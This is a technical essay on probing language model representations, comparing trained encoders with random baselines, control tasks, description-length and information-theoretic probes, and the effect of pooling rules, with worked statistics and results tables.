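The 1 in the numerator counts the trained encoder itself. Under the null hypothesis, the trained encoder's score comes from the same distribution as the random ones, so all 101 scores are equally likely to be the highest. The trained encoder therefore ranks first with probability 1/101, in the top two with probability 2/101, and so on. The formula gives exactly these probabilities if there are no ties.

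Using b/B instead seems natural but produces too many false positives. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation p-values should never be zero*, show that if the null hypothesis is true, b/B falls at or below a threshold α with probability

(⌊Bα⌋ + 1) / (B + 1)

where ⌊Bα⌋ is Bα rounded down. At a threshold of 0.05, this comes to 5.9 per cent with 100 draws and 9.5 per cent with 20. The error gets worse with many tests. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes, each tested with 1,000 random rearrangements of the data. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 will get a p-value of exactly zero, and no correction for multiple tests can remove a zero.

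With a single random encoder, the smallest possible p-value is 1/2. A very large gap can still be persuasive, but only if we assume that scores vary little between random encoders compared with the gap.

A test that redraws all the weights can still leave some dead-salmon artefacts, although Méloux and colleagues write that none can remain. At a threshold of 0.05, it will reject about one in twenty true null hypotheses by chance. The null hypothesis is also false if training has changed only the scale of the weights in a way that helps the probe. The p-value reflects variation between random encoders on one set of sentences, so it doesn't show how the result would vary with new sentences or a second training run.

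### Three experiments with the test

The first version of the paper, from December 2025, used 20 random models in each experiment. The revision of November 2026 uses 100.

In the first experiment, linear probes predicted whether IMDb film reviews were positive or negative. The researchers averaged the token vectors at each layer of the smaller BERT and compared the results with those from fully random versions. They used 1,000 examples and ten-fold cross-validation, so each probe was trained on 900 examples and tested on the other 100. Every layer of the trained BERT beats random guessing by a wide margin, but none is statistically distinguishable from the random models, though BERT's advantage over them tends to grow in the later layers.

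The second experiment tests part-of-speech tagging on 500 sentences from a standard news dataset. The probes take individual token vectors, so there is no sentence pooling. Accuracy peaks in the middle layers, as earlier studies had found. Only the middle layers remain significant when compared with the random models, and the effects are much smaller than in the comparison with the majority vote.

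The third experiment tests whether a language model represents the locations of places. The researchers gave place names to pythia-160m, a small model that reads from left to right, and averaged each name's token vectors. They then used linear probes with a penalty on large weights to predict latitude and longitude. This time the controls are block-random and keep the trained embeddings. R² is about 0.45 at the embeddings and falls to about 0.38 after random layers. (The first version gives 0.12 for the embeddings, which is inconsistent with its statement that random layers lower the score to 0.38.) The final layers of the trained model beat the control, with a reported effect size of about 25 in the first version.

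Méloux and colleagues conclude from this that the model eventually learns to encode more spatial information than its embeddings contain. As in the multilingual study, the comparison with block-random models can't establish that alone. A trained layer with an R² of 0.42 would beat random layers at 0.38 and still fall short of the embeddings at 0.45. Supporting the claim requires comparing the final layers directly with the embeddings.

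An effect size measured in standard deviations of the random models' scores can be very large just because those scores hardly vary, even if the trained layers help little. The difference in R² between the trained and random models measures more directly how much the trained layers help.

### Testing twelve layers at once

Both BERT experiments test every layer, which makes a false positive more likely. If none of the 12 layers were better than random and their results were independent, the probability that at least one would pass a threshold of 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 per cent. Neighbouring layers give similar scores, so the true probability is lower, but still above 5 per cent.

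The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/12, or 0.0042, for 12 layers. The smallest possible p-value was 0.048 with the 20 draws of the first version, and it is still 1/101, or 0.0099, with 100 random models. No layer could pass, even if it beat all 100 by 30 points. To reach the threshold, B + 1 must be at least 240, so the test needs at least 239 draws. The Holm method is less strict than Bonferroni but doesn't help here, because it applies the same threshold to the smallest p-value.

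Méloux and colleagues mention no correction for testing multiple layers. This is odd, because the original salmon study's title includes the phrase "an argument for multiple comparisons correction". The scanner had measured many points in the fish, and some passed an uncorrected threshold by chance. The omission doesn't affect the sentiment result, because a correction can only make significance harder to reach. The part-of-speech result is less secure than it appears, although significance in a run of adjacent middle layers is less likely to be a fluke than significance in one isolated layer.

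A better correction can use the same 100 random models. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* describes it for brain images, where researchers test thousands of points at once. Applied to probes, it first puts the layers on a common scale:

z = (T − mean) / standard deviation

T is a score at one layer, and the mean and standard deviation come from all 101 models' scores at that layer. For each random model, the researcher records M, its highest z across the 12 layers. The corrected p-value for a trained layer with standardised score z_obs is

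p = (1 + number of random models with M ≥ z_obs) / (B + 1)

A layer now passes only if it beats the best layer of nearly every random model. The smallest possible p-value is still 0.0099, so 100 draws are enough for a 0.05 threshold. The method also accounts for the similarity between layers, because the 12 scores used to compute each M come from the same model. *PERMUTOOLS*, a software package for tests of this kind, describes Bonferroni and Holm as overly conservative by comparison.

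Researchers can also avoid most of the problem by choosing one layer in advance. If they need every layer and prefer Bonferroni, the extra draws take fairly little compute, because a random encoder needs no pretraining and each draw requires only one pass over the sentences and one set of probes.

### When the trained encoder does not beat the control

BERT may still encode sentiment better than random models do, despite the sentiment result. With 100 random models, a layer fails the test at the 0.05 level if five or more of them match or beat its score. That could happen even if training usually helped, provided the scores were noisy enough.

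The results here are likely to be noisy. At an accuracy of 80 per cent, the typical sampling error on 1,000 examples is about 1.3 points. Each probe also had 900 training examples for vectors of 768 numbers, which by Cover's result is few enough for a linear probe to fit them perfectly with either encoder. Its accuracy on new reviews would then depend heavily on the penalty.

Wieting and Kiela offer some evidence that training helps with sentiment. In their experiments, replacing random word vectors with pretrained ones raised accuracy by 8.6 and 9.3 points on two sets of film reviews. These figures don't carry over to BERT because the encoders were different, but they make a true gap of zero less plausible.

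Showing that training made no important difference requires a different test. The researcher first decides what gap would be too small to matter, say anything under 2 points, and then calculates a confidence interval for the gap. An interval from −0.5 to 0.9 would support the claim of no important difference. An interval from −2 to 6 would also be non-significant, but it would not rule out a substantial benefit.

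The vectors may still encode the property even if the trained and random models convincingly tie. Méloux and colleagues caution that the information may already be in the embeddings. In Zhang and Bowman's part-of-speech data, for example, knowing the word was enough to predict its tag correctly about 90 per cent of the time. A trained layer then has little room to improve on a random one, however much grammatical information it encodes.

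A different measurement may also reveal a difference that the first one missed. Heap and colleagues had a language model describe each feature that their autoencoders found, then scored how well the descriptions predicted where the features were active. Trained and random versions of Pythia-6.9b, the largest model they tested, got similar scores. But the researchers also counted how many different tokens activated each feature. In the trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while in the random models most features still responded to only one or a few.

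## How the random encoder compares with other controls on probe capacity

A probe's score on a random encoder depends both on the probe's capacity, meaning how complicated a mapping it can learn from its training data, and on what the encoder passes on to it. In Zhang and Bowman's experiments, for example, the same kind of probe did better on an untrained LSTM than on untrained embeddings, because the LSTM had mixed in neighbouring words. The score is therefore an imperfect measure of probe capacity, though researchers sometimes treat it as one.

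A random encoder's score reflects the information in the input, the effect of the architecture and what the probe itself learns. Researchers have studied the probe's contribution more directly by leaving the encoder unchanged and varying the labels, the scoring method or the baseline.

### Random labels for familiar words

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, John Hewitt and Percy Liang keep the trained encoder and replace the labels. For part-of-speech tagging, they give each distinct word one tag, drawn at random in proportion to how common the tags are. The word keeps that tag wherever it occurs, so "dog" might be a preposition throughout the corpus. They call this a control task. No encoder can have learned these labels in training, so the probe has to learn them from its own examples. It can still do well on new sentences, because most of their words also occur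 in the training sentences. The measure of interest is

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table shows percentage accuracies for probes on the first layer of the trained language model ELMo.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

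Adding a large hidden layer to the probe improves accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones, so most of the extra capacity only helps it memorise. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the probe during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably raise selectivity.

The choice is harder when the larger probe is clearly more accurate. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to identify the word that each word depends on grammatically. In the control version, each distinct word is always matched with itself, the first word or the last word. A probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3 per cent on the real task and 93.0 on the control, so its selectivity was negative. A simpler probe scored 89.0 and 82.4. The larger probe may have extracted grammatical information that the simpler one could not, and selectivity alone does not rule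 this out.

Control accuracy also depends on the vectors, because the probe can only apply a word's random label if it can recognise the word. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, by Elena Voita and Ivan Titov, reports that one kind of probe had control accuracies of 96.3 per cent on ELMo's embeddings, 91.9 on its first layer and 89.4 on its second. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also disputes the idea that control accuracy reflects the probe alone. Its method, which prompts a language model for the labels, scored 74.48 per cent on random part-of-speech labels. That would make it the least selective probe in the study, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite.

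Sentence probes need a different kind of control task. Few sentences occur twice, so if each sentence had its own random label, a probe could not predict the labels of new sentences. The random label has to depend on something that recurs. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) bases its controls on position. Its probes predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a language model's written reasoning will succeed. Transplants succeed more often with states from early in the reasoning. One control gives every state at a given position the same random label, so a probe can predict the label only by recognising the position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels beat this second control in all 50 of the study's highlighted cases, so they detected more than position.

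### When selectivity and the random gap disagree

Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's two trained layers with a block-random encoder, an untrained LSTM that reads ELMo's trained word vectors. These are the results for linear probes, in per cent. The control accuracies are calculated from the other two columns.

| Vectors | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity | Lead over untrained LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
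| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | – |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 0.9 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 0.3 |

If we treat each layer as the output of a separate encoder, the trained-minus-random gap puts the first layer ahead, by 0.9 to 0.3. Selectivity puts the second layer ahead, by 31.4 to 26.0. The difference in selectivity is

(96.6 − 97.2) − (65.2 − 71.2) = −0.6 + 6.0 = 5.4

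The second layer is slightly worse on the real tags. It ranks higher only because the probe is much worse at memorising random tags from that layer's vectors.

Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are harder to identify from the second layer, so a probe that still reaches 96.6 per cent must rely more on what the encoder learned about parts of speech. This is plausible, but an encoder could also gain selectivity just by making words harder to identify. Selectivity is therefore more reliable for comparing probes on the same vectors than for comparing different vectors.

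A gap of 0.3 points is also unreliable. When Voita and Titov trained a larger probe with different random seeds, the first layer scored higher with one seed (97.48 to 97.31) and lower with another (97.38 to 97.48).

Noise in the control also matters, because both measures subtract one estimate from another. *Excess Separability* uses probes to look for signs that a language model saw benchmark questions during training, and subtracts a baseline for superficial differences between the texts. Across random splits of the data, the baseline varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the null distribution used for the test. Accounting for this variation raised the study's one significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

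### Counting the bits a probe needs

A probe's final accuracy doesn't show how much data or how large a probe was needed to reach it. Voita and Titov measure this effort by treating probing as a problem of sending messages. Alice has the encoder's vectors and their labels, and Bob has only the vectors. Alice must send him the labels in as few bits as possible, and the total number of bits she sends is the description length.

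In their online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks. The first block has t₁ labels, and she sends each at the full price of log₂ K bits, where K is the number of classes. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on the labels sent so far, and Alice uses the probe's probabilities to compress the next block. A correct label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.015 bits at 0.99. They retrain the probe after each block, so the total is

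L = t₁ log₂ K − [log₂ p₁(block 2) + log₂ p₂(block 3) + …]

where pᵢ(block i + 1) is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to all the correct labels in the next one. The blocks end at 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 per cent of the data and so on up to 100, so a probe that learns early saves bits on everything that follows. In effect, the code adds up performance over many training sizes, whereas Zhang and Bowman compared three.

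The table compares the first layer of trained ELMo with a block-random version. Code lengths are in thousands of bits, and the last column is for ELMo's trained embeddings with no layers above them.

| Task | Accuracy, trained (%) | Accuracy, random (%) | Code, trained | Code, random | Code, embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8 | 95.7 | 192 | 294 | 462 |
| Type of phrase | 86.4 | 77.6 | 570 | 1,081 | 1,149 |
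| Grammatical relation | 94.0 | 90.3 | 74 | 106 | 175 |
| Named entity | 95.0 | 93.5 | 27 | 35 | 40 |
| Semantic role | 91.9 | 84.4 | 212 | 365 | 381 |
| Coreference | 92.9 | 90.7 | 51 | 65 | 60 |

On parts of speech, the random encoder is only 2.1 percentage points less accurate than the trained one, but its code is 53 per cent longer. Voita and Titov therefore argue that code length separates trained from random encoders much better than accuracy does. However, some of the contrast arises because the accuracy gap is expressed as a difference and the code-length gap as a ratio. The random encoder makes 4.3 errors per 100 words and the trained one 2.2, so its error rate is nearly twice as high. In most rows of the table, the ratio of error rates is about as large as the ratio of code lengths.

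Code length adds more to what accuracy shows when the control is random labels. On ELMo's embeddings, a probe with two hidden layers scored 93.7 per cent on the real part-of-speech tags and 96.3 on the random ones, so its selectivity was negative. The code was 173,000 bits long for the real tags and 302,000 for the random ones, because the probe eventually memorised the random tags but needed far more data to do so. A second method, which counts the probe's weights directly in the code length, gave similar results. At the embeddings, accuracy was higher on the random labels in 8 of 10 probe settings, but the code was shorter for the real labels in all 10.

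The ranking can still change with the size of the dataset. Suppose the probe on encoder A needs 1,000 bits to train and then 0.3 bits per label, while the probe on encoder B needs 5,000 bits and then 0.2 per label. With 10,000 labels, A needs 4,000 bits and B needs 7,000. With 100,000 labels, A needs 31,000 and B only 25,000. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020) shows that this happens with both description length and validation accuracy. It proposes instead fixing an acceptable loss in advance and measuring how much data or description length is needed to reach it.

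### Why no encoder adds information about the label

Another line of work asks what a probe would find if nothing limited it. Let T be the label and S the sentence. The mutual information between them is

I(T; S) = H(T) − H(T | S)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits and H(T | S) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the sentence. In this notation, the data processing inequality that Alain and Bengio cited becomes, for an encoder f,

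I(T; S) ≥ I(T; f(S))

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, add a second step. If f never gives two sentences the same vectors, then someone could in principle recover the sentence from the vectors. Recovering it is also a form of processing, so

I(T; f(S)) ≥ I(T; S)

Both inequalities can hold only if the two quantities are equal, so BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does.

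Pimentel and colleagues had to assume that the vectors are unique. The later proof by Nikolaou and colleagues for left-to-right models with random weights also covers trained ones, and they found no collisions in billions of tests on six models. So for these models, a trained network and a random one contain the same information about any label. Measured as mutual information, the trained-minus-random gap is zero. (Pooling can break the equality, because two sentences with different token vectors may have the same average.)

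Pimentel and colleagues propose a control of their own, which they call a control function. It replaces each token's vector R with a vector c(R) that depends only on the word, which removes the context. The gain is

G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

They estimated each of the two uncertainties from the loss of the best of 50 trained probes. In English, a word's part of speech starts with 3.61 bits of uncertainty. Fixed fastText word vectors leave 0.39 bits and multilingual BERT leaves 0.23, so BERT's gain is 0.16 bits. BERT beat fastText on this task in only five of the eleven languages. On grammatical relations, where context matters more, BERT beat fastText in all eleven, but by at most 12 per cent of the total uncertainty.

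In Turkish, the estimated gain on parts of speech was −0.13 bits. A true gain can't be negative, because c(R) is computed from R. The probe learned more from fastText than from BERT with the data available. The estimate also depends on the control. The Turkish gain rose to 0.52 bits when the control was a separate vector for each word that the probe learned from scratch. Choosing between a fully random encoder and one that keeps its trained embeddings raises the same issue.

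### Simple probes or the best available one

The loss of a probe on new data splits into three parts:

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so H(T) minus the loss is at most the true information. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex, because it gives the closest estimate. They see no difference between a probe that learns the task and one that extracts what the vectors encode.

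They also object to control tasks. Real words can be ambiguous ("love" can be a noun or a verb), but a control task gives each word one label, so the ideal solution is a lookup table. Maximising selectivity therefore favours probes that memorise poorly, although memorising words is part of knowing a language.

Hewitt and Liang argued that large probes can mislead. Their probe with a hidden layer often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, probably because it combined two clues that the encoder had kept separate, the capital letter and the final "s". The linear probe made this mistake less often. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the larger probe makes fewer mistakes overall, so it is less likely to mislead. But its accuracy was only 0.1 points higher, which is too small a difference to show which probe misleads less.

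A bigger problem with the argument for the best probe is that if a perfect probe would find the same information in every encoder and in the raw text, we learn nothing about the encoder from its score. Pimentel and colleagues accept this. They write that a perfect probe would teach us about language rather than representations, and call for a proper definition of how easy information is to extract.

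*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) limits the probe to a chosen family V, such as all linear probes. It defines the remaining uncertainty as the lowest expected loss that any probe in V can reach, and V-information as the drop in that uncertainty. Unlike mutual information, V-information can increase when an encoder processes the text. The choice of V becomes a hypothesis about how the encoder stores a property.

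Tiago Pimentel, first author of the 2020 paper, also moved towards this position. In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) call the earlier conclusion unintuitive and trace it to the assumption that the true probabilities are known. Their revised measure describes what an agent with limited knowledge and data can learn, and processing can help by that measure. *Pareto Probing* (2020) compromises by reporting accuracy and complexity together. It keeps only probes that no other probe beats on both accuracy and simplicity, and compares encoders by the resulting curves.

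Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction that Pimentel and colleagues rejected. By the equation above, a low loss can come from high mutual information or from a low KL term, which they identify with the probe learning the task. For a trained and a random encoder that both preserve the sentence, H(T) and I(T; R) are the same, so

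random loss − trained loss = KL for random − KL for trained

The whole gap is then a difference in how closely this kind of probe approximated the true probabilities with the data it had. Training the encoder made the property easier for the probe to learn.

Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that random labels and control functions are nearly equivalent. If we measure both by loss, each estimates the information in the vectors with an error of the form

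KL on the real task − KL on the control

plus terms that don't depend on the probe. Either control therefore works well if the probe fits the real task and the control about equally closely.

Zhu and Rudzicz's derivation assumes that the control labels are independent of the vectors. Hewitt and Liang's labels violate this assumption, because they depend on the word and the vectors identify the word. This dependence is why a probe can predict the labels on new sentences at all. The experiments are also only weak evidence that the two criteria agree. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between them was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because accuracy and loss versions of the same criterion correlate about as weakly. But with correlations this low, the two controls will often lead to different choices of probe.

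Much of the dispute arises because researchers are asking different questions. Those who want to know what can be predicted from a text should use the best probe, while those who want to know what training made easy to extract need to limit the probe and should say in advance how they will limit it.

### What an encoder adds to a baseline

Subtracting a baseline's score can hide what an encoder contributes. Suppose a probe can identify the part of speech of 90 words in 100 from word vectors, and only the other 10, whose part of speech depends on context, from an encoder's vectors. A probe on the encoder alone gets those 10 right and perhaps half the rest by guessing, for a total of 55. The subtraction gives 55 − 90 = −35, even though the encoder provides exactly the information that the word vectors lack.

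Hewitt and colleagues avoid this by giving the probe both sets of vectors. If B is the baseline vector and R the encoder's vector, conditional probing measures

score on [B; R] − score on [B; 0]

where [B; R] joins the two vectors end to end and 0 is a vector of zeros. In the example, the probe on both gets all 100 words right, so the encoder adds 10 points.

They applied conditional probing to the two layers of ELMo, using linear probes and ELMo's embeddings as the baseline. When the baseline's result is simply subtracted from each layer's, the first layer provides 0.20 bits of information about coarse parts of speech and the second provides 0.16. With conditional probing, the figures are 0.22 and 0.20. The first layer still leads, as it did in the comparison with a random encoder, but its lead is half as large. Selectivity had put the second layer ahead. Much of the second layer's apparent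 weakness came from losing information about the word itself, which the baseline supplies in conditional probing.

Conditional probing also gives a different result for RoBERTa. Ordinary baseline subtraction suggests that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers, but conditional probing shows that the information missing from the embeddings survives much deeper. Conditional probing made no difference for named entities and for sentiment, where the probe used an average of the token vectors.

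Hewitt and colleagues used embeddings as the baseline, but the baseline could also be the vector from a random encoder. The result would then show what the trained encoder makes available to the probe beyond what the random one does. Joining the random and trained vectors doubles the length of the probe's input, though, so the probe has more weights to fit and may need more data.

### Gaps near the ceiling

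Raw accuracy gaps can mislead when one task leaves less room for improvement than another. In Voita and Titov's results, training ELMo's layers raises accuracy from 95.7 to 97.8 per cent on parts of speech, and from 69.1 to 75.2 per cent on classifying the relation between two words or phrases. The second gap is almost three times as large in points, but training removes 49 per cent of the errors on the first task and only 20 per cent on the second.

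Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, divide the gap by the room available:

normalised score = (frozen − random) / (fine-tuned − random)

A score of 0 means the pretrained layers help no more than random ones, and 1 means they do as well without fine-tuning as with it. The study trained four small left-to-right models on Wikipedia text and tested whether they could find the part of a sentence that answers a question such as "Who took a walk?" The figures are F1 scores, given as percentages, which measure overlap with the correct answer.

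| Size of layers (parameters) | Random | Frozen | Fine-tuned | Raw gap | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 24.2 | 36.4 | 44.6 | 12.1 | 0.60 |
| 3.2 million | 25.3 | 39.6 | 53.3 | 14.3 | 0.51 |
| 18.9 million | 25.5 | 43.6 | 63.8 | 18.1 | 0.47 |
| 56.7 million | 26.1 | 44.7 | 65.8 | 18.6 | 0.47 |

The raw gap grows with model size, but the normalised score falls. Larger models gain more from pretraining but even more from fine-tuning, so pretraining accounts for a smaller share of the total gain. Reporting only one of these columns would therefore give an incomplete picture of how the effect of pretraining changes with size.

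Any problem with the gap also affects the normalised score. In the "frozen" and "random" conditions, the researchers still trained the token embeddings for the task. When they also froze the embeddings, except that of the token separating the question from the sentence, the gap fell to 2.7 and 3.6 points in the two larger models and was indistinguishable from zero in the smaller ones. Most of the original gap therefore depended on adapting the embeddings. The score is also unstable when fine-tuning barely beats the random model, because the denominator is close to zero.

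### Encoded but not needed

Even a large gap that survives all these controls doesn't show that an encoder uses the property. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Abhilasha Ravichander, Yonatan Belinkov and Eduard Hovy tested this by making a property useless during training. They trained sentence encoders on the inference task MNLI, but kept only sentence pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. For comparison, they trained the same encoders on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs. They repeated the experiment for the grammatical number of the subject and of the object, keeping only singular ones.

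The table shows probe accuracy in per cent for an LSTM with mean pooling. Chance is 50.

| Property | Pretrained word vectors, property varies | Pretrained word vectors, property constant | Random initial word vectors, property varies | Random initial word vectors, property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

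Making tense useless for the training task hardly changed the probe's accuracy, even when the word vectors started out random. The control is imperfect because other verbs in a sentence could still vary in tense. But the results provide no evidence that these encoders represent tense because their training task requires it.

Comparing a trained encoder with a random one can only show that training made a property easier to extract, because the random encoder has no task to perform. Testing whether the trained encoder needs the property requires changing its vectors and seeing whether its predictions change. Ravichander and colleagues point to such interventions as a promising alternative.

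They also built an artificial task for which they knew exactly what information the encoder needed. The task was to determine whether two strings began with the same letter, a or b. They inserted the letter c at a random later position in half of the strings, where it had no bearing on the answer. A probe could still detect the c well above chance. Making the encoder smaller lowered the probe's accuracy but left accuracy on the main task unchanged, which suggests that an encoder with more capacity than the task requires keeps information it doesn't need.

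## How the pooling rule changes the random baseline

The pooling rule often affects a random encoder's score much more than a trained encoder's. An untrained network can appear to encode almost no information under one rule and a lot under another, and the difference between the trained and random scores can even change sign.

### One untrained LSTM, two pooling rules

Conneau and colleagues probed a two-layer LSTM that reads each sentence in both directions, starting from pretrained fastText word vectors. To pool its vectors, they took either the last state or the largest value in each dimension across all the words. The table compares untrained versions with versions trained to translate English into French. Scores are percentages, and each gap is the trained score minus the untrained one.

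| Task | Untrained, last | Untrained, max | Trained, last | Trained, max | Gap, last | Gap, max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 36.7 | 73.3 | 83.5 | 80.1 | 46.8 | 6.8 |
| Word content | 43.8 | 88.8 | 55.6 | 58.3 | 11.8 | −30.5 |
| Tree depth | 28.5 | 46.2 | 42.4 | 51.7 | 13.9 | 5.5 |
| Top constituents | 76.3 | 71.8 | 81.6 | 81.9 | 5.3 | 10.1 |
| Bigram shift | 49.8 | 70.6 | 62.3 | 73.7 | 12.5 | 3.1 |
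| Tense | 84.9 | 89.2 | 88.1 | 89.5 | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| Subject number | 84.7 | 85.8 | 89.7 | 90.3 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Object number | 74.7 | 81.9 | 89.5 | 89.1 | 14.8 | 7.2 |
| Odd man out | 51.1 | 73.3 | 52.0 | 73.2 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Coordination inversion | 64.3 | 68.3 | 71.2 | 75.4 | 6.9 | 7.1 |

On word content, training seems to add 12 points if we look at the last state and to remove 30 if we look at the maximum. Almost all of this reversal comes from the untrained network:

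gap(max) − gap(last) = [trained(max) − trained(last)] − [random(max) − random(last)] = 2.7 − 45.0 = −42.3

A researcher who compared the two rules only on trained networks would see a difference of less than three points and might conclude that the choice hardly matters. But the trained columns come from two separate networks, each trained with the pooling rule in its column, so some of the difference between the gaps may come from training.

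The untrained last state probably scores low on word content because of how an LSTM updates its memory. At each step the network multiplies its old memory by a forget gate, a number between 0 and 1, and then adds new content. With small random weights the gate stays near 0.5, so a word's contribution roughly halves at every step, and only about a thousandth of it is left after ten more words. Taking the maximum over positions avoids this problem because each word strongly affects the state at its own position, where it can set the largest value in some dimensions.

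Max pooling also reveals sentence length, since the largest of many numbers tends to be larger than the largest of a few. For independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the largest of 5 averages 1.16 and the largest of 28 averages about 2.0. Neighbouring LSTM states aren't independent, but the maximum should still rise with the number of words.

The difference doesn't depend on a powerful probe. In the supplement to the paper, Conneau and colleagues report that a linear probe on the untrained network gets 32.6 per cent on sentence length from the last state and 66.2 from the maximum. (The word-content scores in the table already come from linear probes.)

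Words can be hard to recover even with max pooling. The same study max-pools an untrained eight-layer convolutional network, which also starts from fastText vectors but adds position vectors to them. The network scores 90.3 per cent on sentence length but only 17.1 per cent on word content. The random baseline therefore depends on both the architecture and the pooling rule.

### The doubtful score on odd man out

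The untrained LSTM's 73.3 per cent on odd man out is hard to believe, because detecting that a random noun or verb has replaced the original should require knowing which words go together. Averaged fastText vectors score only 54.2 per cent. The linear probes in the supplement show the same jump, from 49.9 per cent with the last state to 73.0 per cent with max pooling, so the result isn't a misprint.

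Conneau and colleagues were also puzzled, because information about word position shouldn't help when the replaced word can be anywhere in the sentence. They suggest that some other bias of the architecture explains the result. In a preliminary check on sentences that people had also judged, the untrained network labelled 83 per cent as modified, although only about half were. Training barely changed the score. With max pooling, six of the seven training tasks gave between 73.2 and 73.6 per cent.

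Wieting and Kiela's random LSTM scored 49.7 on odd man out and 55.2 on bigram shift, while Conneau and colleagues' max-pooled LSTM scored 70.6 on bigram shift. Padding may explain Conneau and colleagues' higher scores. Wieting and Kiela found that taking the maximum over padding tokens, in batches sorted by length, inflates scores on other sentence-classification tasks. This could raise odd man out scores only if original and modified sentences had different amounts of padding, which neither study tested.

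The max-pooled scores on odd man out and bigram shift are weak evidence about untrained networks until someone explains the discrepancy. The scores on word content and sentence length are stronger evidence, since Wieting and Kiela got similar scores from their random LSTM, 94.1 and 72.8.

### A BERT with no trained weights

Jawahar and colleagues ran the same ten tasks on the [CLS] vector at every layer of BERT, and again on a BERT whose weights were all random. They report the trained score and its lead over the untrained score, so the untrained score is the difference between the two. The last column shows what Conneau and colleagues got from a classifier given only the sentence's length. All figures are percentages.

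| Task | Random BERT, layer 1 | Random BERT, layer 12 | Trained BERT, layer 12 | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 91.9 | 90.9 | 69.5 | 100 |
| Word content | 0.1 | 0.1 | 49.1 | 0.2 |
| Tree depth | 29.8 | 27.8 | 34.7 | 18.1 |
| Top constituents | 54.6 | 39.3 | 76.5 | 9.3 |
| Bigram shift | 50.0 | 50.0 | 86.4 | 50.6 |
| Tense | 63.8 | 61.8 | 89.5 | 56.5 |
| Subject number | 67.4 | 63.8 | 84.0 | 50.3 |
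| Object number | 50.4 | 60.3 | 78.7 | 50.1 |
| Odd man out | 50.0 | 49.9 | 65.2 | 50.2 |
| Coordination inversion | 50.0 | 49.5 | 74.9 | 50.0 |

The score for object number is 50.4 at layer 1, 63.5 at layer 2, and at least 60 at every later layer, so the layer 1 score looks like a failed probe or a misprint.

At the top layer, BERT with random weights scores 21 points higher than trained BERT on predicting sentence length. The random model scores between 90.9 and 92.5 at every layer, so the trained model's decline across layers comes from training and not from depth alone. Jawahar and colleagues suggest that training makes the model store more complex information and less about simple features like sentence length.

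The difference in word recovery between the random BERT's [CLS] vector in this table (0.1 per cent) and the untrained LSTM's last state (43.8 per cent) doesn't isolate the effect of pooling. The LSTM kept its pretrained fastText vectors, while nothing in the random BERT had any training, and the architectures also differ.

Pretrained word vectors probably matter most on tense, where the main verbs in the test sentences do not appear in the probe's training data. The untrained LSTM scores 84.9 on this task with the last state, and random BERT scores 61.8. Training therefore appears to add 28 points in BERT but only 3 in the LSTM.

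### Why the random CLS vector seems to contain no words

When attention is nearly even, the [CLS] token receives almost a plain average of the whole input. Let c be its constant starting vector, m the average of the tokens' input vectors, and A the table of random weights that the attention layer applies to that average. After the first attention step, and before the rescaling, the two pooled vectors are roughly

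CLS pooling: c + Am

mean pooling: m + Am

Mean pooling includes m unscaled because each token carries its own input forward, whereas the [CLS] token carries forward only the constant c. In the random transformer that Chi and colleagues analysed, each entry of m has a variance of about 1/n and each entry of Am about 0.094/n. For 20 tokens, the sentence-dependent part of each [CLS] entry therefore has a typical size of 0.07, added to a constant with a typical size of 1. The corresponding sentence-dependent part under mean pooling is more than three times as large.

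This explains much of the table. Swapping two words or two clauses leaves m unchanged, so bigram shift and coordination inversion stay at chance. Sentence length can be recovered from m because the average position vector depends on the number of tokens. Common words also affect m somewhat, which would explain why random BERT does better on tense and subject number than a classifier given only the length.

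That last result makes the word-content score odd. If the vector contains enough information about words to help with subject number, a probe should do better than guessing among 1,000 words, yet it scores exactly the 0.1 per cent that guessing would give.

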